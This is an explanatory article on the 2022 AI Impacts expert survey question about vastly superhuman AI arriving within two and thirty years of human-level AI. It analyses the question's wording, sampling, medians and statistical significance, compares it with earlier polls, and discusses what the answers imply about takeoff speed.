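# The 2022 AI Impacts survey question on vastly superhuman AI two and thirty years after human-level AI

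## What the survey asked, and who answered

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group based in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine-learning researchers. Among other things, it asked them to suppose that human-level AI one day exists, meaning that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. How likely is it that AI "vastly better than humans at all professions" will exist within two years of that point, and within thirty? The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports median answers of 10% and 60%. When researchers were asked the same question in 2016, the medians were 10% and 50%.

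The survey is one of a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The question derives from a poll that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–13. AI Impacts files it under "Probability of superintelligence", so "the superintelligence question" is a convenient name for it, though that word does not appear in the question.

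### Why anyone would ask

If AI reaches roughly the level of human workers, it might pull ahead of them gradually over decades, or it might far surpass them before a government can draft a law about it. Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff". Some use "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts months, while others include one that lasts several years.

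The best-known reason to expect a fast takeoff is the idea of an intelligence explosion. Machines that can do every task can also do AI research. They find improvements to AI, the improved AI finds the next improvements sooner, and the cycle repeats. Whether the cycle speeds up or stalls depends partly on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, and on how long research has to wait for chips and experiments.

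If thirty years passed between human-level AI and something vastly better, people could watch the machines at work, find out what goes wrong, and change their laws and training methods in response. With only two years, they would need to have done most of that beforehand. A researcher who gives a high probability to vastly superhuman AI within two years is predicting a fast takeoff on most definitions. One who gives a low probability for two years and a high one for thirty also expects vastly superhuman AI, but more slowly.

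### The wording, piece by piece

The AI Impacts questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI would therefore exist if machines could do all the work, even if firms went on employing people out of habit or by law.

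A system that outperformed people at nearly every task but was worse at plumbing than a good plumber would not meet this definition. "Human-level" is a loose label for HLMI, because the definition requires machines to do every task at least slightly better and more cheaply than human workers.

The questionnaire continues, "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." Respondents had to give the probability of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions", which a bracket explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". They filled in one percentage for "within two years of that point" and another for "within thirty years".

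The opening assumption makes both answers conditional. Let $T$ be the year in which HLMI first exists and $S$ the year in which vastly better machine intelligence first exists. Respondents gave

$$P(S \le T+2 \mid \text{HLMI exists at some point}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S \le T+30 \mid \text{HLMI exists at some point}).$$

The two-year and thirty-year periods both start at $T$, so the answers can't be used to work out when HLMI will arrive. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2035 and another who expects it in 2150 can both answer 10% and 60% without disagreeing about anything the question covers. Even someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive can answer by supposing that it does.

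AI Impacts asked separately when HLMI would arrive, and the combined forecast in 2022 put the chance of HLMI existing by about 2060 at 50%. If the length of the gap does not depend on the date of HLMI, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2060 *and* that vastly superhuman AI follows within thirty years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Other routes to vastly superhuman AI by 2090, such as HLMI in 2070 and a gap of ten years, would add something to that. The two forecasts therefore do not imply a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2090.

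The two sets of questions also differ in a smaller way. When AI Impacts asked for the date of HLMI, it told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The superintelligence question has no such instruction, so a respondent who thought that a war or a ban might follow HLMI could give a lower answer for that reason.

The question used fixed-years framing, in which the surveyor sets the years and the respondent gives the probability. The opposite method fixes the probability, say at 50%, and asks for the year. AI Impacts used both methods to ask about the date of HLMI, but only fixed years here. The thirty-year window includes the first two years, so the second percentage must be at least as large as the first. A respondent who answered 10% and 60% was assigning 10% to the first two years, 50% to the next twenty-eight, and 40% to later or never.

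Because the question covers "all professions", AI that was vastly better than any physicist or programmer but only slightly better than a nurse would not count. The "or" in the bracket means that AI could also qualify by being vastly cheaper. If a machine did a surgeon's work only slightly better than a surgeon, at a thousandth of the price, and the same held in every other profession, the condition would be met even if no machine were much cleverer than the people it replaced. Most people picture something quite different when they hear "superintelligence". AI Impacts put no number on "vastly" for either ability or price.

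### The researchers and the procedure

AI Impacts took everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and divided them at random between its own survey and one run by another team. It then looked for email addresses in papers, other public data and the records of two earlier surveys, and wrote to about 4,271 people. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022 it received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey. Zach Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and John Salvatier analysed the data.

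The full questionnaire fills 42 printed pages. AI Impacts told participants to expect about 15 minutes, so it gave each of them only a random selection of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 371 people answered the superintelligence question, half of the 738 respondents and just under 9% of the people contacted.

Much of the drop from 738 to 371 comes from the random assignment of questions, and some may come from people giving up partway. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 536 people (73%) reached the end in 2022. Because random assignment gives each question to a fair sample of everyone taking the survey, a smaller group makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. Whether the 738 were themselves typical of the field is a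 separate question. Assignment was not random for people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, or in a related one that other researchers ran in 2019. They got the questions they had answered before, so that AI Impacts could compare the same people over time.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace mainly describes the 2023 round, but she calls the other rounds very similar. The invitation was deliberately vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about risk. The team tested the questions by having trial respondents say aloud what they thought each one meant as they took the survey. In 2022 the team asked respondents for no special preparation, writing in the introduction, "Please just give us your current best guesses." The respondents knew machine learning well, but they were making quick estimates about something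 no one has experienced.

AI Impacts cleaned the data before analyzing it. It made trivial fixes, such as deleting a "%" typed into a number box, and set aside answers that could not be true. Someone who gives 40% for two years and 20% for thirty has misread the question, since whatever exists within two years also exists within thirty. Answers that added up to exactly 100% could also be a sign of misreading, as if the person had divided a single total among the boxes. AI Impacts dropped these only when the same person had given impossible answers elsewhere.

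These exclusions removed few responses. For 2022, Grace and colleagues list exclusions only from the questions about when particular milestones will arrive, and none from the superintelligence question. Out of 5,218 responses to the milestone questions, they excluded 92 for falling probabilities, 27 for the suspicious totals, and about a hundred for being incomplete or having no usable number.

### The two companion questions

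The superintelligence question is the second of three that AI Impacts grouped under the heading "Intelligence explosion", which starts by repeating the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that all three questions had the same wording six years earlier.

The first of them, the speedup question, has the same opening assumption and the same two time limits, but it asked respondents for the chance that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase", with a factor of ten as the example, "as a result of machine intelligence". It is about the world's technology, while the superintelligence question is about how good or how cheap the machines are. Either could happen without the other. Even with vastly better AI, new drugs might still need years of trials and new factories might still need years of building. And a very large number of machines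 only slightly better than people might be enough to speed up technological improvement tenfold.

In the last of the three, the argument question, respondents read an argument attributed to "some people". According to this argument, if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

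This argument explicitly describes an intelligence explosion, but only as something the loop *could* cause. A respondent can therefore find the argument broadly correct and still doubt that an explosion will happen. The argument also starts from the point when AI does nearly all research and development, which might be years before machines can do every task. Grace and colleagues present the answers as views about the five years after HLMI, but the wording respondents read does not mention HLMI.

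| | Starting point | Time limit | Form of answer | Answers in 2022 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup question | HLMI | 2 and 30 years | percentage | 339 | 20% and 80% |
| Superintelligence question | HLMI | 2 and 30 years | percentage | 371 | 10% and 60% |
| Argument question | AI does nearly all research and development | under 5 years | one of five bands | 386 | "about even chance" (41–60%) |

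The three groups of respondents partly overlap. They gave 1,096 answers in total, but only 738 people took part, so some people must have been in more than one group. One sentence in the 2024 paper mistakenly gives the time limits of the superintelligence question as "2 and 20 years". The second limit is 30 years in both the questionnaire and the paper's own table.

### What a median is

The median is the middle answer, the 186th, when the 371 answers are sorted from lowest to highest. At least half the respondents gave that number or less, and at least half gave that number or more. A few extreme answers hardly move the median. If ten respondents had answered 100% instead of 70%, the two-year median would still be 10%.

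A median doesn't show how widely answers are spread. On the argument question, for example, the median answer was "about even chance", but only 21% of respondents chose it. Another 46% thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be right, and 33% thought it likely or quite likely. The median fell in the middle because neither of these groups was a majority.

A median can also be far from the mean. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, and nearly half put it at 10% or more.

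The two medians together may not match any one respondent's answers. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the post that announced the results, wrote that "the median respondent" believes there is a 60% chance within thirty years (the post leaves out the two-year figure). This is ordinary shorthand, but it suggests an actual person. Suppose three respondents gave these chances for two and thirty years: 0% and 60%, 10% and 20%, and 50% and 90%. The medians would be 10% and 60%, but none of the three gave that pair of answers.

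## The answers in 2022 compared with other years

AI Impacts asked the superintelligence question again in 2023, and the medians were the same as in 2022. The table compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, and gives the number of respondents in brackets.

| Survey | Respondents to the whole survey | Within two years of HLMI | Within thirty years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% (213) | 50% (214) |
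| 2022 | 738 | 10% (371) | 60% (371) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% (281) | 60% (282) |

Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of the earlier rounds, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but the groups invited differed more. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and offered each participant $50. The 2023 survey was nearly four times as large as the 2022 survey but produced fewer answers to the superintelligence question, because AI Impacts put the question to a much smaller share of participants. About one in ten answered it, compared with one in two in 2022.

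A fourth round took place in 2024, and AI Impacts published the results after October 2025 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The short description on its website gives no figures for the superintelligence question, so this comparison stops at 2023. The subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", which presumably refer to when researchers expect AI to reach various abilities, not to the gap after HLMI.

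Answers varied widely around the stable two-year median. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, give an interquartile range of 1% to 25% for 2016, meaning that a quarter of respondents gave vastly better AI within two years at most a 1% chance and another quarter gave it at least 25%. They give no such range for thirty years; the 50% median comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). For the later rounds, Grace and colleagues chart the answers in the 2025 journal version of their paper but state only the medians. They have made the anonymized data public, so anyone can work out the means and quartiles for 2022.

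### The poll that the question came from

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups a similar question between November 2012 and May 2013. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The second came from two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Most of them did technical work, and they shared the view that the field should return to the goal of building AGI. The third group consisted of members of the Greek association for AI, and the fourth of the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

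| Group | Replies | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The thirty-year figures in the bottom row and the 2016 survey suggest a large fall in expectations, from 75% to 50%, but this could come entirely from a change in who answered. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies. The median of a combined group always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, so without the AGI group the thirty-year figure would have been between 50% and 60%, and the two-year figure between 5% and 10%. AI Impacts got similar numbers from machine-learning researchers in later years.

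Response rates also differed among the four groups. Müller and Bostrom had organized conferences that the first two groups attended, and about half of one group and two thirds of the other responded. Only 10% of the Greek association did. The invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, so recipients had a fair idea of the subject before deciding whether to take part. The total of 170 is slightly higher than the number of people who responded, because Müller and Bostrom counted anyone in two groups twice.

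The two sets of answers would be hard to compare even if the same people had given both, because AI Impacts changed the poll's definitions of both HLMI and the more capable machine intelligence that might follow it. The poll defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents then gave the chance that, within two or thirty years of HLMI, machine intelligence would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

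The 2016 definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much harder to meet than the 2012 definition, so it will probably be met later. A machine that was as good as an ordinary accountant, teacher or programmer, but could not do a plumber's job, might have met the 2012 definition and still been decades away from meeting the 2016 one. Under the 2012 definition, the two-year period would start earlier, with more progress still needed to reach vastly superhuman AI, so one would expect lower answers to the older question.

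The difference in end points should have the opposite effect, making answers to the old question higher, because greatly surpassing people in most professions is easier than being vastly better in all of them. AI Impacts then made its own end point easier to reach by also counting AI that is vastly cheaper. It's not clear which of these changes matters most, and no simple correction turns one set of answers into the other.

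AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it worried that people had read the old one as a relatively low level of performance. Müller and Bostrom themselves wrote that it might have been better to specify what "most" meant.

Their poll reports a mean and standard deviation for this kind of question, which the published text of the later surveys does not. For two years, the mean was 19%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave much higher answers than everyone else. The standard deviation was 24 points. For thirty years, the mean was 62%, below the median of 75%, because a minority gave very low answers. The standard deviation was 35 points. It would have been about 29 if respondents had picked numbers evenly at random between 0 and 100, so the answers were more concentrated towards the two ends of the scale than random guesses would be.

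### Whether the rise from 50% to 60% is real

Only the thirty-year median changed between 2016 and 2022, by ten percentage points. A small change in who answered could have produced that difference, so it may not reflect a shift in opinion.

It helps to look at the share of respondents who gave an answer above some cut-off, such as 50%. If a survey draws $n$ people at random from a large population, and a fraction $p$ of that population would answer above the cut-off, the standard error of the share in the sample is

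$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Near the median $p$ is about one half. With 214 respondents the standard error is then 3.4 percentage points, and with 371 it is 2.6. The standard error of the difference between the two surveys is

$$\sqrt{3.4^2 + 2.6^2} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}.$$

By the usual 95% standard, the share would have to change by about 1.96 standard errors, or a little over 8 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

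A much smaller change can move the median by ten points, because most people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose that nobody answered between 50% and 60%, and that many people answered exactly 50% or exactly 60%. If 105 of the 214 respondents in 2016 answered 60% or more, that is 49% of them, and the median is 50%. If 189 of the 371 respondents in 2022 answered 60% or more, that is 51%, and the median is 60%. The median rises by ten points even though the share rises by only two, which is less than half of one standard error.

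These counts are invented, and the true change may have been larger. Given the medians, no more than half of the 2016 respondents answered above 50%, and at least half of the 2022 respondents answered 60% or more. The share answering 60% or more could therefore have risen from 49% to 51%, or from 35% to 60%, which would be far larger than the noise. Finding out how much it rose would require comparing the individual answers from the two years, for instance by counting how many people in each survey answered 60% or more.

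The 2023 result is mild evidence that something changed, since a new set of respondents again produced a median of 60%. But getting 60% twice in a row would not be surprising even if opinion had stayed the same, with the population split evenly between people who say 50% or less and people who say 60% or more. Each survey would then be roughly a coin toss between the two medians. Pooling the 2022 and 2023 answers gives 653 respondents and reduces the standard error for the later years to 2.0 points. The threshold for a convincing difference from 2016 only falls from 8.4 points to 7.7, and could not fall below 6.7 with any number of new respondents, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 214 people who answered in 2016.

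All this assumes that each survey was a random sample of the same population. But only 21% of those contacted took part in 2016 and 17% in 2022, and the field changed in between. Differences in who chose to reply would add to the sampling error. The medians for the companion questions did not change over the same period, which makes it less likely that respondents had generally come to expect faster progress after HLMI. I would therefore treat 50% and 60% as roughly the same answer until someone publishes a comparison of the underlying data.

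Round answers can also hide a change in opinion. If 15% of respondents answer exactly 10%, the share answering below 10% can rise or fall by several points without changing the median. Three identical two-year medians therefore rule out a large shift in opinion, but not a moderate one.

A better test would use the people who took part in both 2016 and 2022. Their replies could show whether individual researchers had changed their minds or whether the two surveys had reached different researchers. Following the same people can also measure the change more precisely than surveying two separate groups of the same size. For example, if answers to the thirty-year question had a standard deviation of 35 points in both years, as in the 2012–13 poll, the change in the mean between two separate groups of 50 would have a standard error of 7 points. This would fall to just under 4 points if the same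 50 people answered both times and their two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7.

The 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues compares each year's respondents as a whole group and gives no results for repeat respondents. Following only repeat respondents would also have a weakness, because all of them were already publishing in 2015. If newcomers to machine learning think differently from their older colleagues, opinion in the field could shift without any of the repeat respondents changing their mind.

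Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between the first two rounds. They wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The results that Grace and colleagues compare with their own are about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, so they provide no figure to put between 50% and 60%. Combining surveys by different teams into one series could also be misleading, because the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey but 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

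### The forecast date of HLMI moved much more

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers brought forward their forecasts of HLMI itself by more than a decade. AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers about dates and averages the curves. The average reaches 50% at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys.

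This change is much larger than chance variation would explain. Grace and colleagues tested it on the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, comparing averages after trimming the most extreme answers. The 2023 group expected an even chance of HLMI about 12.5 years sooner than the 2022 group did, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The wider choice of publication venues doesn't explain the change either, because within the 2023 survey, people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had not gave dates for HLMI that differed by about three months.

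Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, so those surveyed in 2023 were still slightly more cautious about very early arrival than those surveyed in 2016.

The thirty-year window starts when HLMI arrives, so it moves with the HLMI forecast. Suppose a researcher was sure in 2022 that HLMI would arrive in 2060, and gave a 60% chance of vastly better AI within the following thirty years, by 2090. If the researcher now expects HLMI in 2047 and still gives 60%, the window ends in 2077. The forecast for vastly better AI has moved thirteen years earlier, even though the answer to the superintelligence question hasn't changed.

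The events of 2023 could have affected both forecasts, since someone who had just watched AI improve faster than expected could reasonably conclude that it would also improve faster after HLMI. The medians provide no evidence that many respondents drew this conclusion, but they are not a sensitive test of it. The average date of HLMI shifts a little whenever anyone gives an earlier year, and 1,714 people answered that question in 2023. The median on the superintelligence question changes only when enough people move from one round number to another, and only 282 people answered the thirty-year part. With samples of 371 and 282, the share of respondents above a cut-off near the median could have changed by 7 points between 2022 and 2023 without being distinguishable from chance.

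## What the two numbers can and cannot mean

One way to read 10% and 60% together is to compare them with a constant rate. Suppose that in each year after HLMI, vastly better AI has the same chance of arriving if it hasn't arrived already. A 10% chance within two years leaves a 90% chance that it is still to come, and thirty years contain fifteen such periods, so

$$P(S \le T+30) = 1 - 0.9^{15} \approx 79\%.$$

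Starting from the thirty-year answer instead gives

$$P(S \le T+2) = 1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 6\%.$$

Compared with a constant rate, either the two-year median is high or the thirty-year median is low. AI Impacts reports the medians but doesn't make this comparison, and the interpretations that follow are not the survey's findings.

Very different beliefs fit both numbers. One person might think there is a 5% chance of an intelligence explosion, with AI leaping ahead almost as soon as HLMI exists, and that otherwise the chance is about 3% a year. Another might think there is a 35% chance that AI never becomes vastly better at all professions, perhaps because some jobs leave little room for improvement, and that if it does happen the chance is about 8% a year. Asking about a hundred years after HLMI as well would have distinguished these views, because the first person would put the chance of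 vastly better AI by then at about 95% and the second at about 65%.

A constant rate is only a baseline for comparison. If AI needed a long period of steady improvement after HLMI to become vastly superhuman, it would have almost no chance of doing so in the first two years and a much better chance later. A two-year median of 10% is hard to reconcile with every respondent holding that view.

### How little two medians show about individuals

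The two medians need not describe any one respondent, but they do show that respondents did not all assume a constant rate. If they had, each choosing their own rate, the people with higher two-year answers would also have had higher thirty-year answers. The same person would have been in the middle both times, and a two-year median of 10% would have gone with a thirty-year median of 79%.

The medians imply that at least one respondent expected something other than a constant rate. At least 186 of the 371 respondents answered 10% or more for two years, and at least 186 answered 60% or less for thirty. Those groups add up to 372, so at least one person must be in both. The true number is probably much larger, but finding it would require the individual answers.

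Rounding could also explain part of the mismatch. A respondent who believed in a constant rate and a 60% chance within thirty years should have written 6% for two years, but many people would round that to 5% or 10%. At a constant rate, 5% in two years corresponds to 54% in thirty, and 10% to 79%, so a small change in the first answer implies a large change in the second.

### Whether the companion answers fit

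The 2022 medians on the speedup question, 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, also imply a higher yearly chance in the first two years than later. At a constant rate, 20% within two years would mean 96% within thirty, and 80% within thirty years would mean 10% within two.

Respondents therefore gave higher odds to technology improving about ten times faster than to AI becoming vastly better than people. These answers can be consistent even though vastly better AI is the obvious cause of such a speedup, because the speedup mainly requires AI that is good at research and engineering, not AI that is vastly better than people at *all* professions.

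The thirty-year answers are harder to reconcile. Ten years of tenfold progress would equal a century at the old pace. Since AI is itself a technology, anyone who expects the speedup to start soon after HLMI should usually expect vastly better AI well before the thirty years are up. Some of the 20-point gap could come from people who expect the speedup to start late, and some from people who apply the word "dramatically" to less than a tenfold increase. The two questions also went to groups that only partly overlapped, so the gap between the medians may not match the gap in any one person's answers.

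The answers to the argument question were spread across all five bands, as AI Impacts reports:

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |

In 2022, 54% of respondents chose "about even chance" or higher, and 67% chose "about even chance" or lower. A writer can report a majority on either side by including the people who chose "about even chance" in that side's total.

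The argument claimed only that a feedback loop "could" speed up progress, so it is unsurprising that its median was higher than the 20% chance of a speedup within two years. In a chart caption, however, Grace and colleagues describe respondents as judging how likely it is that progress "becomes" more than ten times faster, which turns an opinion about an argument into a forecast.

In their overall summary, they write more carefully that the median participant across the three questions "did not overall expect" an intelligence explosion but gave it substantial credence. This is fair if an explosion means a change within a few years. Over thirty years, the median respondent thought both dramatic outcomes more likely than not.

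### What "vastly cheaper" would let in

The right answer depends partly on how fast costs would fall after HLMI, because AI can meet the condition by being "vastly cheaper", with no gain in ability.

Recent AI prices suggest that the fall could be very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score over time on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

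If costs fell 13-fold a year, a machine that cost the same as a human worker when HLMI arrived would cost 1/169 as much two years later. Most people would probably call that vastly cheaper. If the trend applied to every profession, the chance of meeting the condition within two years would be far above 10%, even if the machines got no cleverer. But this inference combines two unrelated sources, and there are several reasons to doubt that the trend would apply.

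Answering exam questions is a small part of most jobs. A robot plumber needs a body, and better software does not make motors, metal and electricity 13 times cheaper each year. The condition covers all professions, so the profession where costs fall most slowly determines when AI meets it. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

The rate also depends heavily on what is measured. In the same data, costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

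Prices fall more slowly as a level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years. This slowdown is a good reason not to extend the 13-fold rate over thirty years. It is a weaker objection to using that rate for the two-year window, because prices have fallen fastest for newly reached levels of performance, and HLMI would be one. However, Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. To that extent, the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper technology.

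The 2022 respondents had little of this evidence. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the fall from 2023 onwards, and the coarser evidence goes back only to November 2021, seven months before the survey opened. Some respondents may also have overlooked the words in brackets and pictured only a much more intelligent machine. The medians cannot show how many took "vastly cheaper" literally, but if most did and also expected prices to fall this fast in every job, the two-year median should have been much higher.

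### Tasks at the start, professions at the end

The definition of HLMI is about every *task*, while the superintelligence question is about all *professions*. Grace and colleagues write "all tasks" in the caption of their chart of answers to the superintelligence question, but elsewhere in the same surveys this change of wording goes with an enormous difference in the answers.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when HLMI would arrive and others when machines would reach full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060 and of FAOL by 2164. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2023 surveys too. If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so there should be almost no gap.

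Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents' answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) differ. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Considering real jobs may have made them think of obstacles. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have pictured firms replacing their workers despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible.

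Any of these habits could have affected answers to the superintelligence question, though the survey authors don't discuss this. A respondent who expects HLMI in 2060 and FAOL in 2164 should think AI has almost no chance of being vastly better than humans at all professions by 2090, thirty years after HLMI, because it would not yet be even slightly better at all of them. The median answer of 60% suggests most respondents weren't thinking about professions in that way. They may have taken "all professions" to mean "everything".

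The forecasts do not strictly contradict each other. Respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2164, which is consistent with roughly a 30% chance of vastly better AI by 2090. But I expect the thirty-year median would have been lower if respondents had gone through a list of jobs before answering the superintelligence question.

According to AI Impacts, the median respondent in 2016 gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years, but gave machines an even chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job only within 50. HLMI must by definition be able to do AI research, so the automation of that research can't come later than HLMI. Someone who pictured HLMI as not yet able to do AI research would have started the thirty years before the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion could begin, and so might have given lower answers than the definition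 called for.

### The effect of fixing the years

When AI Impacts asked about dates, it gave half the respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The two methods should agree, but the fixed-years group gave consistently later forecasts. In 2016, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the fixed-years group gave it only 30%. In 2023, the fixed-years group reached a 50% chance after 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group after 17.

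If the same effect applies to the superintelligence question, which used only fixed years, asking "How many years after HLMI until there is a 50% chance?" would produce answers that imply a faster takeoff than the published medians do. Assuming a constant rate between the two medians, the chance reaches 50% about 22 years after HLMI. Halving that, as happened with the HLMI date in 2023, would give 11 years.

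That number is an illustration and shouldn't replace the survey result. The effect may be weaker for a question that starts from an imagined event, and offering "two years" as a time limit may make a quick arrival seem more plausible. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which method is more accurate. They average the two for dates but can't do that here, so the 10% and 60% include whatever bias comes from fixing the years.

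### Whether the respondents are a good guide

Only 17% of the researchers contacted in 2022 replied, and the rest may have had different views. In the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, Grace argues that such rates are normal for large surveys of specialists. The FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys that invited more people tended to have lower rates. It also cites a recent survey of AI researchers with a 4% response rate.

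A sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal, so it is more useful to look at who replied. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. The underrepresentation of these groups has no obvious effect on the answers to the superintelligence question, but Grace and colleagues did not test for one.

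People fascinated by superintelligence may have been more willing to take part. However, in 2023 only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also points out that people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%, as the whole group. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the extinction result, but only indirect evidence about the speed of takeoff.

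Grace's reply about people dropping out fits the 2023 survey better than the 2022 one. In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end, which left little room for bias from dropouts. In 2022 only 73% did, so more sceptics could have left before reaching this question. But the 2023 survey, which also paid people to take part, produced the same medians of 10% and 60%, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the 2022 result.

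Respondents also had little time. Grace and colleagues estimate that the whole 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes, which probably left a minute or two for imagining the decades after HLMI. Few had probably prepared an answer, since only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about even the date of HLMI. A quick answer can draw on years of experience with AI research, but it won't reflect a worked-out model of how chips, experiments and automated researchers would interact.

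Expertise in machine learning doesn't solve this problem. The researchers who ran the survey write that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that subject specialists have often forecast badly. They take the wide disagreement between respondents and the large effects of wording as further signs of inaccuracy. But they also note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when errors point in different directions and cancel out. It would not remove an error that most respondents shared, such as one caused by asking about fixed years or by overlooking "vastly cheaper".

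More broadly, Grace replies that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But Grace also calls the forecasts rough estimates, and says they are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers. The difference between 10% and 6% in the constant-rate comparison is therefore too small to be strong evidence on its own.

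Some critics suspect that people who write a small percentage mean something far smaller. Grace answers that a person whose true estimate was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and this argument is even stronger for an answer of 10%. But AI Impacts labels 10% "a small chance" in its fixed-probabilities questions. A researcher who thought vastly better AI within two years was unlikely but possible might likewise have written 10% to mean a small chance, without weighing it against 5% or 15%.

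## How the figures are used in arguments about fast takeoff

Writers have drawn quite different conclusions from the low two-year answer and the much higher thirty-year answer, partly because many report only one.

In the results section of their paper, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts "allocate a low probability for a fast takeoff" but a significant one to superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. The abstract mentions only the thirty-year result, so people who read nothing else would not learn that the same experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

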